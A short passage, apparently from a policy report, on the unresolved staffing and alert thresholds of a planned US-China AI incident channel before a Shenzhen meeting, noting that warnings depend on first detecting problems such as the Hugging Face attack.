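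Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society warns that China's diplomats have little power over the agencies that run AI policy, so a message could reach someone who can't act on it. The channel also depends on the sender knowing that something has gone wrong. Washington couldn't have warned Beijing about the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't understood them.
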